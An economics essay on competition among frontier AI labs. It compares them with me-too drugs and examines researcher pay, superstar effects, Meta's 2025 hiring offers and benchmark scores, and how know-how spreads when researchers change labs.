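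Derivative drugs earn profits that pay for risky research, which complicates Angell's proposal. If companies dropped their derivative projects, the money might go to novel ones, as she hopes, but the companies would also lose those profits. Humira, which treats rheumatoid arthritis, was the third drug of its kind on the American market and became the world's best-selling drug. Its maker, AbbVie, used the profits to put more than $200 million into a search for Alzheimer's treatments.

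### Where the comparison fits AI

The timing test from the drug studies also works for chatbots. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in the same month and share the top of Epoch AI's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A large final training run alone can take three months or more, so OpenAI can hardly have built its model by copying Anthropic's, and the two labs were racing. Open-weight labs four months behind have had time to copy, especially because improving an existing model is much faster than training a new one.

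Patents make the two industries different. A drug company usually patents its molecule before trials begin, and reporting rules prevent it from developing the drug in secret. Rivals can therefore see what it is testing, but they have to find a different molecule. An AI lab can hide its experiments, but once a method is known, rivals can usually adopt it. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it. Copying therefore takes less original work in AI than in medicine, but secrecy makes it harder for leading labs to avoid repeating each other's experiments.

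Clinical trials add to the difference between me-too drugs and chatbots. Among drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014, first-in-class drugs had spent an average of 9.8 years in clinical trials and follow-on drugs 8.9, according to *Timelines of translational science*, so coming second saved less than a year. No regulator makes an AI lab repeat its rival's tests, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at what was presumably a fraction of the development cost. A chatbot that only catches up may therefore waste less than a me-too drug does. Labs racing at the frontier can't save development costs this way, so the comparison with drugs fits them better.

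Later entrants can take the lead in both industries, as Lipitor did among statins, but in AI a new leader does more to speed up later progress. A better statin helps patients but does little to help researchers find the next class of drug, whereas a better AI model helps researchers build its successor. A late chatbot therefore advances the frontier if it beats the leader, but not if it only matches it.

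### Cheaper chatbots and faster progress

Customers clearly gain from close substitutes. By Epoch AI's count, the price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, far more than the discounts on follow-on drugs. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Competition explains only part of these price drops, because labs also learned to run models more efficiently.

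The two causes affect the pace of progress differently. When a lab becomes more efficient, it can serve the same customers with fewer chips and use the rest for research. When it cuts its profit margin, the money goes to customers and the lab has less to spend. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which rivals selling the same product undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. If labs behave like drug companies, thin profits would also push them towards safer and more derivative research. But the drug companies that responded most to extra money were short of cash, and a lab with generous investors can take risks that its sales would not support.

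Having many similar products does not by itself mean that breakthroughs have slowed. *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the share of cancer-drug approvals based on a new mechanism fell from 38 per cent in 2009 to 12 per cent in 2020. But total approvals rose so much over that period that the share alone is a poor measure of how often new mechanisms appeared. AI releases can mislead in the same way, because most new models don't set a record, however often records are broken.

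The pace of improvement in the best models does not suggest mere imitation either. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, two months after GPT-4 lost its long lead. Closer rivalry may have contributed, but Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and to labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months after the estimated turning point, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

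## Does paying researchers more produce more research?

Drug companies that received extra money through Medicare started more projects, but AI labs that spend more on researchers may not get more research, because few people can do the work. If the labs only bid against one another for the same people, pay will rise and the amount of research will stay the same.

### Price or quantity

*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) treats spending on researchers as their number multiplied by their average pay. Doubling spending therefore doubles the number of researchers only if average pay stays the same. If the number is fixed, pay doubles and nobody does any extra research.

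Most markets fall between these extremes, and the elasticity of labour supply measures where. It is the percentage by which the number of workers grows when pay rises by 1 per cent. Suppose it is 0.2, so that pay has little effect on numbers, and labs double their total wage bill. If pay is multiplied by w, the number of researchers is multiplied by w^0.2, and the two together must come to 2:

w × w^0.2 = w^1.2 = 2, so w = 2^(1/1.2) = 1.78

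Pay rises by about 78 per cent and headcount by about 12 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. Its last column assumes that research depends only on the number of researchers, with a parallelisation exponent of one half.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in headcount | Rise in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 12% | 6% |
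| 1 | 41% | 41% | 19% |
| 2.4 | 23% | 63% | 28% |
| 5.7 | 11% | 80% | 34% |

The best-known evidence for a low elasticity comes from Goolsbee (1998). *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* compares US government research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers, and finds that much of the extra money went into higher wages. Between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. Mining, civil and chemical engineers did little defence work and got no such increase, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), so a general boom in engineering is an unlikely explanation.

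Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government money produces may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. The higher wages also hurt companies that received no government money. When defence projects raised the pay of electrical engineers, computer makers had to pay their own engineers more and could afford less research. AI labs can have the same effect on one another, and on universities and start-ups that hire from the same pool.

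But Goolsbee's result applies only to spending on people. Romer considers the objection that extra money could buy equipment, and answers that salaries make up most research spending. Equipment took only 5 to 7 per cent in American universities in the 1990s. AI labs, however, spend much of their budget on compute. The $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 would have paid 5,000 researchers a million dollars each. Rising pay therefore wastes a smaller share of an AI lab's budget than of an ordinary research budget, though spending on chips raises a separate question about their supply.

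Frontier labs can hire more researchers even if the total number of AI researchers is fixed. Suppose 10,000 people can do AI research and 1,000 of them work at frontier labs. The labs raise pay by 10 per cent and nobody new enters the field, but 100 people leave universities and other companies to join them. The elasticity of researcher supply is then zero for the field but one for the frontier labs. A single lab can attract people even more easily, because it can also hire from its rivals.

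### Why a few researchers earn so much

Pay has risen fastest at the top. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a university postdoc, $1 million for a typical researcher at a frontier lab and more than $30 million for a star. For the price of one star, a lab could hire 30 typical researchers. Epoch AI argues that pay would differ enormously even if ability differed only a little, so the star may not do 30 times as much research.

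The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It arises when one person's work can reach a very large market and several good people cannot replace one excellent person. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but few people remember who came second. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor. Among truck drivers, who each serve one customer at a time, the ratio is only 1.4.

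AI researchers meet both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and the same few models serve them all, so one improvement reaches everyone. Extra researchers are also a poor substitute for better ones, because a lab has enough chips for only so many large experiments. In an example from Epoch AI, a lab can run ten at a time. A star learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all find the same two.

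The same is true if researchers find ideas at random. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each researcher finds a fixed share of the remaining ideas. If that share is a third, the first researcher finds 33 per cent of all the ideas, the second 22 per cent and the third 15 per cent. The value of adding another researcher of the same quality therefore falls quickly, and this applies to stars too if there are already many of them.

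Rivalry is another reason for high pay. Suppose two evenly matched labs expect the leader to earn $5 billion and the other to earn $1 billion. A researcher who makes one lab's research 2 per cent better might raise its chance of leading from 50 to 55 per cent. Because leading brings in an extra $4 billion, that increase is worth $200 million to the lab. If the researcher would otherwise have joined the rival, the lab's chance would have fallen to 45 per cent, so it could sensibly pay up to $400 million. The two labs together still earn $6 billion, and research has sped up by 2 per cent at most. Economists call a payoff convex when rewards rise faster and faster as performance improves, and a race to be first is an extreme case.

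A convex payoff also explains why pay is a poor measure of how much research a person adds. In the example, nearly all the value of the hire comes out of the rival's expected profit, through business stealing. A lab can therefore pay a researcher a lot without expecting the very large output that people usually infer from high pay. The rival would make the same calculation about the same researcher, so each lab has good reason to bid, and most of the money ends up with the researcher.

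The strength of this argument depends on how much a lead is worth. A lab can charge high prices only while nobody else has a comparable model, so even a short lead brings in money, but the extra profit from a typical seven-week lead would rarely justify a nine-figure offer. Labs may be paying for a chance at a much larger eventual payoff, since Epoch AI suggests that automating a large part of human work could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. They may also have overestimated how much one person matters, a possibility Epoch AI mentions.

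The differences in ability could still be large. In Epoch AI's own example, the star gets 50 per cent more out of the same chips, which is a large gain for a lab that cannot buy more. Nobody has a good way to measure the real differences, because existing tests of research skill mostly use small, isolated tasks, while real projects involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and many colleagues. Labs also pay top researchers for things other than research talent, such as managing teams and knowing the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run.

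Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (*Nature*), object to the idea of the star researcher. They call it a version of the software industry's legend of the "10x engineer", who is supposedly ten times as productive as a colleague. Their main evidence is a study of papers from 1900 to 2011, which found that larger teams produced work with more impact, even after allowing for self-citation. They also cite AlphaFold and the worldwide team that first detected gravitational waves. They argue that technology firms that want faster science would do better to build strong institutions than to bet on individuals.

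The evidence about teams doesn't settle whether stars are worth their pay. A team of a hundred can still depend on the person who decides which experiments to run, and Epoch AI's argument is about that decision. Sanders and Schneier have a stronger argument, which is that if researchers on modest salaries leave because a colleague earns a hundred times as much, the star's extra research has to make up for the research lost. They advise universities to do the opposite of the big firms by raising pay for students and postdocs and limiting it for well-known professors.

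### What happens when researchers move for money

Some of the best evidence on hiring comes from outside AI. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) uses Census data to follow 760,000 US inventors. Inventors who joined large, established firms earned 12.6 per cent more than those who joined young firms, and their innovative output fell by 6 to 11 per cent. Each unit of innovation therefore cost 20 to 27 per cent more in pay. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for inventors' ages and occupations.

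Akcigit and Goldschlag explain the fall with a model in which an inventor has an idea that could displace an established firm. A young firm would use the idea, but the established firm gains by hiring the inventor at a higher wage and shelving the idea to protect its existing business. The higher pay therefore leads to less innovation, as the firm intends.

This model fits some kinds of AI hiring better than others. A large technology company could hire the founders of a start-up that threatens one of its products and never build what they had planned. A lab competing with two others has much less reason to shelve a promising method, since a rival would probably find it within months. Inventors at large firms may also produce less because of things like meetings and approvals, which would slow a large AI lab too.

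The biggest change for AI researchers has been the move out of universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to Census records of their jobs and pay. Industry employed 48 per cent of them in 2001 and 68 per cent by 2019. After inflation, pay for the top 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1 per cent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

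Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with similar people who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so the comparison removes some of the differences between people who move and people who stay. Three years later, those who had gone to industry earned 63 per cent more than the others. They published about 65 per cent fewer papers and received 530 per cent more patents. That increase was from a low base, since the move raised the chance of receiving any patent in a year by only 6 percentage points.

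Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar fall among computer scientists who joined six large technology firms, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Five years after the move, they published 57 per cent fewer papers than researchers who had taken tenure-track university jobs, with AI papers down 46 per cent and other papers down 65 per cent. By a rough calculation, the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because researchers choose these firms. The estimate is too high if the researchers had been publishing unusually quickly to attract an offer, and too low if their output would otherwise have kept rising.

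The firms do seem to hire for research ability. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose papers were accepted at ICLR, a leading AI conference, with researchers whose papers were rejected despite similar referee scores, which ICLR publishes for both groups. Acceptance raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of the six firms by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next three years, with the largest effect among students and postdocs. So when the firms outbid universities, they take many of the people universities would most like to keep.

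### What papers and patents miss

Miserocchi and colleagues think the fall in publications is more likely to mean that firms stopped researchers from publishing than that the researchers stopped doing research, which would be worse for the frontier. By 2019 industry employed 68 per cent of AI researchers in the Census data but accounted for only 32 per cent of AI papers. An experiment that a lab keeps secret doesn't appear in papers or patents, but it may lead directly to a better model. Patents also mainly show what a firm wants to protect.

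Studies of research quality have had mixed results. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six firms became less likely to write anything that others cited, but more likely to write an AI paper that ranked in the top tenth for citations. Both findings could be true if firms release only a few results and choose important ones. These studies cover only published work, and firms often keep the work that advances the frontier to themselves.

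Secrecy may explain some of the high pay. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20 per cent less than in comparable industry jobs if they let them publish. At that rate, a lab that stops its researchers from publishing must pay them about 25 per cent more, and it gets no extra research for the money.

There is also good reason to think that moving to industry can increase a researcher's real output, because large experiments need chips that universities don't have. In a variation on Epoch AI's example, suppose one lab can run ten experiments and another can run thirty. A star researcher learns something from three in ten experiments, and a very good researcher from two in ten. If the star works at the smaller lab, the two labs together learn 3 + 6 = 9 things. If the two researchers swap places, the labs learn 2 + 9 = 11, so research increases by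 22 per cent without anyone entering the field. If the labs had equal numbers of chips, the swap would make no difference.

High pay can speed up the frontier by moving the best researchers to the labs with the most chips, which can usually afford the highest pay. Rivalry may also draw researchers away from those labs, because a lab that has fallen behind may be the most willing to pay, as Meta was in 2025. The effect then depends on how many chips that lab has for its new staff.

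If the number of chips stays the same, hiring from universities speeds up the frontier by a smaller percentage than it raises headcount. Suppose a lab hires 10 per cent more researchers, and people count for three-tenths of research input and chips for the rest. Research input then rises by about 3 per cent. If the pace grows with the square root of research input, it rises by about 1.4 per cent. But the labs also lose some of the open research they use. The Census data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how large either effect is at today's frontier labs.

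### Does high pay bring in new researchers?

The elasticity of supply is usually low for a year or two and much higher over a decade. Goolsbee accepted that higher pay would eventually draw more people into science, though he thought it a roundabout way to get them. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment in American engineering courses was "remarkably sensitive to career prospects". (This is the same Rosen who described the superstar effect.)

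The response to higher pay can be large, as it was in petroleum engineering. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) reports that rising oil prices and a wave of retirements raised petroleum engineers' pay by 25 to 35 per cent from 2003 to 2013. Their numbers grew by 58 per cent according to one government survey and 200 per cent according to another, which gives elasticities of 2.4 and 5.7. New bachelor's degrees in petroleum engineering rose from 252 in 2003 to 1,383 in 2015. Lynn and colleagues warn that the estimates are imprecise and that rapid growth is easier for a small profession than for a large one.

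The extra graduates arrived late. Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and only two-thirds of 2015's American graduates found jobs in the industry, down from 95 per cent in 2014. Kuehn and Salzman describe this as a common pattern in engineering, where training takes years and employers cannot easily find substitutes. Pay jumps first, new graduates follow, and there may then be too many of them for the jobs available.

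AI research has grown in much the same way. In the Census data, the number of AI researchers in American industry rose from about 7,500 in 2001–2010 to about 18,000 in 2011–2021, while their average pay rose by about 30 per cent after inflation. Those figures give an elasticity of a little over 3, far above the 0.2 in the worked example, but this overstates the effect of pay on the amount of research, because some of these people came from universities and others would have joined an exciting new field without a pay rise.

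Foreign researchers accounted for much of the growth, as they often have. Romer reports that the number of American citizens earning doctorates in natural science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 between 1986 and 1995, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. The supply of researchers in the United States therefore depends on visas as well as pay. The number of students starting full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in the United States fell by 9.9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), although total doctoral enrolment held steady.

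Star salaries have not kept students in computing either. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling* reports that graduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by 14 per cent in autumn 2025. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduate enrolment in computer science rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 a year later (MarketWatch, 2026). Students choosing a degree have to consider the prospects of an ordinary graduate, which a few pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars hardly change. The students who leave computing may not be the ones who would have become leading AI researchers, but many of those researchers started out in the same courses.

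Higher pay also takes time to add researchers. A doctorate takes four to eight years after a first degree, so a student who began one in 2025 because of AI pay would finish between 2029 and 2033. Physicists and programmers who retrain could arrive much sooner, but people learn which large experiments are worth running slowly, and mostly by working at labs that run them. By the time the new doctoral graduates arrive, labs may need fewer of them because AI models are already taking over part of the labs' research.

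## What did Meta's 2025 hiring offers buy?

In 2025 Meta offered AI researchers more money than any lab had before, mostly to hire them away from labs that were ahead of it. Outsiders have since tested several of the new team's models, which gives some idea of what very high pay can buy. But the effect of pay is hard to separate from Meta's other changes, because it was also building much larger data centres and reorganising its AI work.

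### From Llama 4 to Superintelligence Labs

Meta's main AI models had been the Llama family, which anyone could download. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) describes the reception of Llama 4 that spring as tepid. *Life After Llama* reports that critics also alleged the model's training data contained answers to benchmark questions.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a start-up that labels data for training AI models, valuing it at about $29 billion. Meta also hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer, along with members of his team. Meta still owns the stake, so only part of the $14.3 billion can count as the cost of hiring them. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, joined Meta to run AI products and applied research.

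On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that listed 11 new hires, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. Seven of them had worked at OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, and Meta also hired from Google and Anthropic. Soon afterwards it recruited Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models, and Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, OpenAI researchers who had worked on reasoning models.

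The reorganisation began almost immediately. By August Wang oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was shutting at least one team. Meta also paused hiring for the new division, except for posts it considered critical.

### Which figures are reliable?

The Scale AI price is well documented, but the researchers' contracts are private. Most of the pay figures come from rivals or unnamed sources.

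Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and more than that in yearly pay. Other reports disputed that the offers included such bonuses. *Wired* reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some people. Zuckerberg said in July that many of the published numbers were inaccurate, but did not deny that Meta paid a large premium for the best people.

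These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. According to Lutz, Meta's offers often included stock that the researcher owned immediately, and someone could easily call a very large first-year payment a signing bonus. But Altman had a reason to make the offers sound extravagant, since he was telling his own staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries".

The largest reported figure, up to $1.5 billion, is the least useful. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta offered a package worth that much to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The total assumed top bonuses and a strong rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount.

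Even if all 11 people in Zuckerberg's memo had received $300 million each, the highest credible figure, Meta would have owed them $3.3 billion over four years, less than a quarter of what it paid for its stake in Scale AI. Each person would have received $75 million a year, nearly 190 times the median pay of about $400,000 that Lutz gives for Meta's research scientists.

### What rivals did, and who left

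Altman first said that nobody important had accepted Meta's offers. Within days several OpenAI researchers had left, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that it felt as if a burglar had broken into their home. Kopytoff (2025) reports in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* that Chen also promised to revise pay. By the start of 2026 OpenAI had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees take ownership of their stock sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

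OpenAI's retention pay meant spending more to keep researchers it already had, without adding new ones. Much of the extra pay was in stock, though, which costs shareholders money but doesn't directly reduce the budget for chips.

Apple declined to match Meta's offer to Pang. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane", and his company, xAI, hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta. Microsoft hired more than 20 people from Google.

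Meta lost people as well as gaining them. At least eight employees left the new division within two months of the announcement, according to a Business Insider report summarised by TipRanks. Most were long-serving staff who had helped to build Meta's core AI infrastructure. Meta replied that some turnover was normal in an organisation of that size. Among the recruits, Ethan Knight left the central research group, TBD Lab, within weeks, and Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal reportedly never started there, according to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025). So the 11 names in the memo overstate Meta's net gain, perhaps by a lot.

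Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta. He had delayed his departure until the company launched its new assistant, Muse, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). He had spent 11 years at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2023, then moved to Thinking Machines Lab and back to Meta. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, adds that two of his Thinking Machines co-founders left OpenAI that August, Luke Metz for Meta and Barret Zoph for Google.

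Some moves brought in people from outside the leading labs. Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) reported that Apple lost at least four more AI researchers around January 2026, two of whom joined Meta. Haoxuan You joined Superintelligence Labs and Bailin Wang went to work on Meta's recommendation systems, so only the first move added a researcher to the labs near the frontier.

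### Meta's models since

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new division, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. The table gives scores on the Artificial Analysis index, and each row uses the version current at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Meta | OpenAI's flagship | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 | 57 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 59 | 60 |
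| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 62 or less | 66 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 53 | 58 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | 62 | 65 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tests kept changing. The original Muse Spark scored 52 in April, but its score had dropped to 43 by July, when Muse Spark 1.1 came out with a score of 51. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) therefore reported an eight-point gain in three months, even though 51 is lower than the original's April score. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, when only Meta's partners could use its strongest version, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* now lists it at 37.

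By mid-October Meta seemed to have nearly closed the gap. Its strongest model was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). Meta said it had caught up with the frontier (Bell, 2026, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*).

Two weeks later, Meta looked much weaker on a new version of the index. Muse Wonder, the version that developers can pay to use, scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), while Opus 5.5 again scored 58. Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offers only to subscribers to its coding tool, led one of the nine tests, on professional documents. But OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places overall, and Google's best model came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full presumably scored no more than that.

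The new index relies more on private tests, which labs cannot train for, so Meta's earlier scores may have overstated how capable its models were. But the newer tests are also harder, and may simply show differences that the older ones missed. Meta was not the only developer affected, since the best open-weight model fell from three points behind the leader to 12 behind when the index changed.

Meta and the leader, Anthropic, are both improving quickly. On the new version alone, Meta gained seven points between Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, and Anthropic gained seven between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

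Labs with far less money than Meta did about as well. In July Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, which spent a small fraction of what OpenAI did on research compute in the year to June 2025. Z.ai's spending may have grown since then, and it could learn from the leaders' published work and products. Still, it matched Meta while paying far lower salaries. In late October Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 46, two points above Muse Wonder.

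### Did the labs that lost researchers slow down?

OpenAI is the best place to look for effects of the hiring on rival labs, because most of the researchers in Zuckerberg's memo came from there. Nine months after they left, OpenAI's best model was tied for first on the index. In July 2026 its best model was one point behind the leader. In September it was at least four points behind and scored no higher than Meta's preview model. But on the new index, it was one point behind in late October and three points behind in November.

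OpenAI's flagship led Anthropic's best model by four points in April and trailed it by three in November. The departures could have contributed to this relative decline, especially if the researchers who left had been working on projects that would have taken a year to produce results. But most of the decline came a year or more after they left, and Anthropic may simply have made better choices.

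A slowdown of a realistic size would be hard to detect anyway. Suppose OpenAI lost a tenth of the value of its research staff through the departures, a huge loss from so few people. If people again count for three-tenths of research input, with an exponent of one half, OpenAI's progress would slow by only about 1.6 per cent, or about a fifth of a point a year on Epoch AI's index.

The scores count against the most extreme view of how much star researchers matter. In Epoch AI's example, a lab that had to replace its star with a very good researcher would learn a third less, and a loss that large should have shown up in its models. OpenAI kept pace with the leaders, so it probably had other people who could make the same decisions as the researchers who left.

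### How much did the offers change the frontier?

The evidence fits best with Meta having lagged behind and then caught up a little. It went from a model that disappointed its users to one that ranked fourth, and some later models came closer to the top. None of its models had set a record on Epoch AI's index by August 2026. Meta may have had good reason to pay for catching up, because its business is advertising. Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, told the *Washington Post* that anyone who raised Meta's profits by 10 per cent would be underpaid at $100 million. Meta's profit in 2024 was $62.4 billion, so a 10 per cent rise would be worth $6.2 billion. Meta could earn that with a good model that never led the rankings.

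Much of the hiring money only moved people between employers. It raised the pay of researchers who were already in the field, and the competition for them led OpenAI to pay more to keep its remaining researchers. Tulloch's return to Meta lasted about a year. The money may also have let some recruits run experiments that they could not have run elsewhere, if Meta had the most compute per researcher, as Zuckerberg told The Information, a technology news site. But he was trying to attract staff at the time, and nobody outside the labs can check his claim.

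There is less evidence that Meta put more pressure on the leaders. Meta competed on price in the cheaper part of the market. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Muse Spark 1.1 as a cheap rival to better-known models, and in November Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task. At the top of the market, Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task, while GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 and scored 13 points higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already overtaking one another every few weeks, so a fourth rival some way behind probably gave them little extra reason to hurry.

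It is hard to tell whether the new researchers caused even Meta's catch-up, because Meta's compute also grew. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that the new models handle unfamiliar tasks better because they build on larger and stronger base models. That suggests that chips mattered as much as people, although such large training runs also need skilled researchers. Llama 4 was also unusually poor, so Meta's next model would probably have improved on it even with the same staff.

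Muse Spark is the best evidence that Meta improved its methods as well. Meta says the model matched Llama 4 Maverick, one of its models from the year before, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Mertens and colleagues measured shared improvements in method across the industry worth a little more than twofold a year. If Meta's figure is right, it was improving several times faster than that. But it had started from an inefficient model, and some of the methods it lacked were public by then, including those DeepSeek had published for R1. The recruits from OpenAI could have brought others, or just known which approaches were not worth trying.

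## When researchers change labs, does know-how spread?

Meta wanted its recruits partly for what they had learned at OpenAI and Google. When a researcher moves from one frontier lab to another, the number of frontier researchers stays the same, but more labs may now have that researcher's knowledge, because the colleagues who stayed behind still have it. Two labs can use the same method at the same time, which they can't do with a chip.

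### What a departing researcher carries

智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article with reporting from the technology site 36Kr, describes what Chinese researchers call a model's "recipe": its size, its data mix, its training route, and the small tricks that make a large run work. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, or more than 100 million (about $14 million). A hire who has already seen the wrong choices fail can therefore save a lab far more than a year's salary. One headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

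Parts of a recipe can be written down, such as the proportions of the data or a list of failed experiments. Judgement is harder to write down. An experienced researcher can often guess whether an odd result is a bug, or whether a gain in a small model will vanish in a large one. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, calls this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by doing the work. It spreads mainly when people change jobs, but a lab can also learn from people it never hires. 智能涌现 reports that job interviews are the most frequent source of leaks, because candidates explain how their current team works.

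A researcher's move can therefore help the field even if it hurts the lab they left. Suppose three labs each know one useful method the others lack, and one researcher moves from each lab to the next, in a circle. Every lab still has the same number of people but now knows two methods. A lab would do better still if it could keep its own people while hiring from the others. But if all three labs kept their people, nobody would move and each lab would know only one method.

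Gilson describes this as a collective action problem. Technology firms in a region may all gain if staff move freely, but each firm has a reason to stop its own staff from leaving. He argues that California solved the problem by accident.

### Silicon Valley and the non-compete clause

A non-compete clause is an employee's promise not to join a competitor, or start a competing business, for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses since the 1870s, while Massachusetts enforced them. Gilson uses this difference to explain why Silicon Valley kept producing new firms and products while Route 128, the technology cluster outside Boston, declined. He cites a study of semiconductor engineers with patents, which found that those in Silicon Valley changed jobs within their region eight times as often as those around Route 128. Early Silicon Valley employers took legal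 action against people who left, and accepted job-hopping only when that failed.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) used a monthly government survey to measure how often college-educated men in computing changed employers between 1994 and 2001. On average, 1.95 per cent of them did so each month. The rate in California was 1.1 percentage points higher than for similar men in other states, and Los Angeles and San Diego had much the same rate as Silicon Valley. Outside computing, Californians were no more likely than others to change jobs.

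The results fit Gilson's account but don't prove it. When Fallick and colleagues counted only moves from one computer firm to another, the rate was high in Silicon Valley but not in the rest of California, which points towards local culture more than state law. They also couldn't confidently distinguish California's rate from Massachusetts's, and they had no data on the contracts people had signed. Most importantly for AI, they measured how often people moved, not whether the moves sped up innovation.

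Their theoretical model does suggest when job-hopping should help. Several firms each try a design whose quality is random, anywhere from zero to some maximum. With g firms, the best design averages g/(g + 1) of the maximum, which is 50 per cent for one firm and 75 per cent for three. Workers then move to the firm with the best design, where their skills are worth more. But people and firms invest less in skills if a later employer will take part of the benefit. In the model, adding another firm is still worthwhile as long as workers keep more than (g − 1)/(3g − 1) of the value they help to create after moving. That threshold is a quarter with three firms and never exceeds a third.

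Star AI researchers may well keep more than a third of that value, given what labs pay them. But the model covers investment in people's skills, while AI labs spend most heavily on experiments. A lab that expects departing researchers to take its results to other labs has less reason to pay for experiments, unless it expects to profit before they leave.

### Stars who move alone

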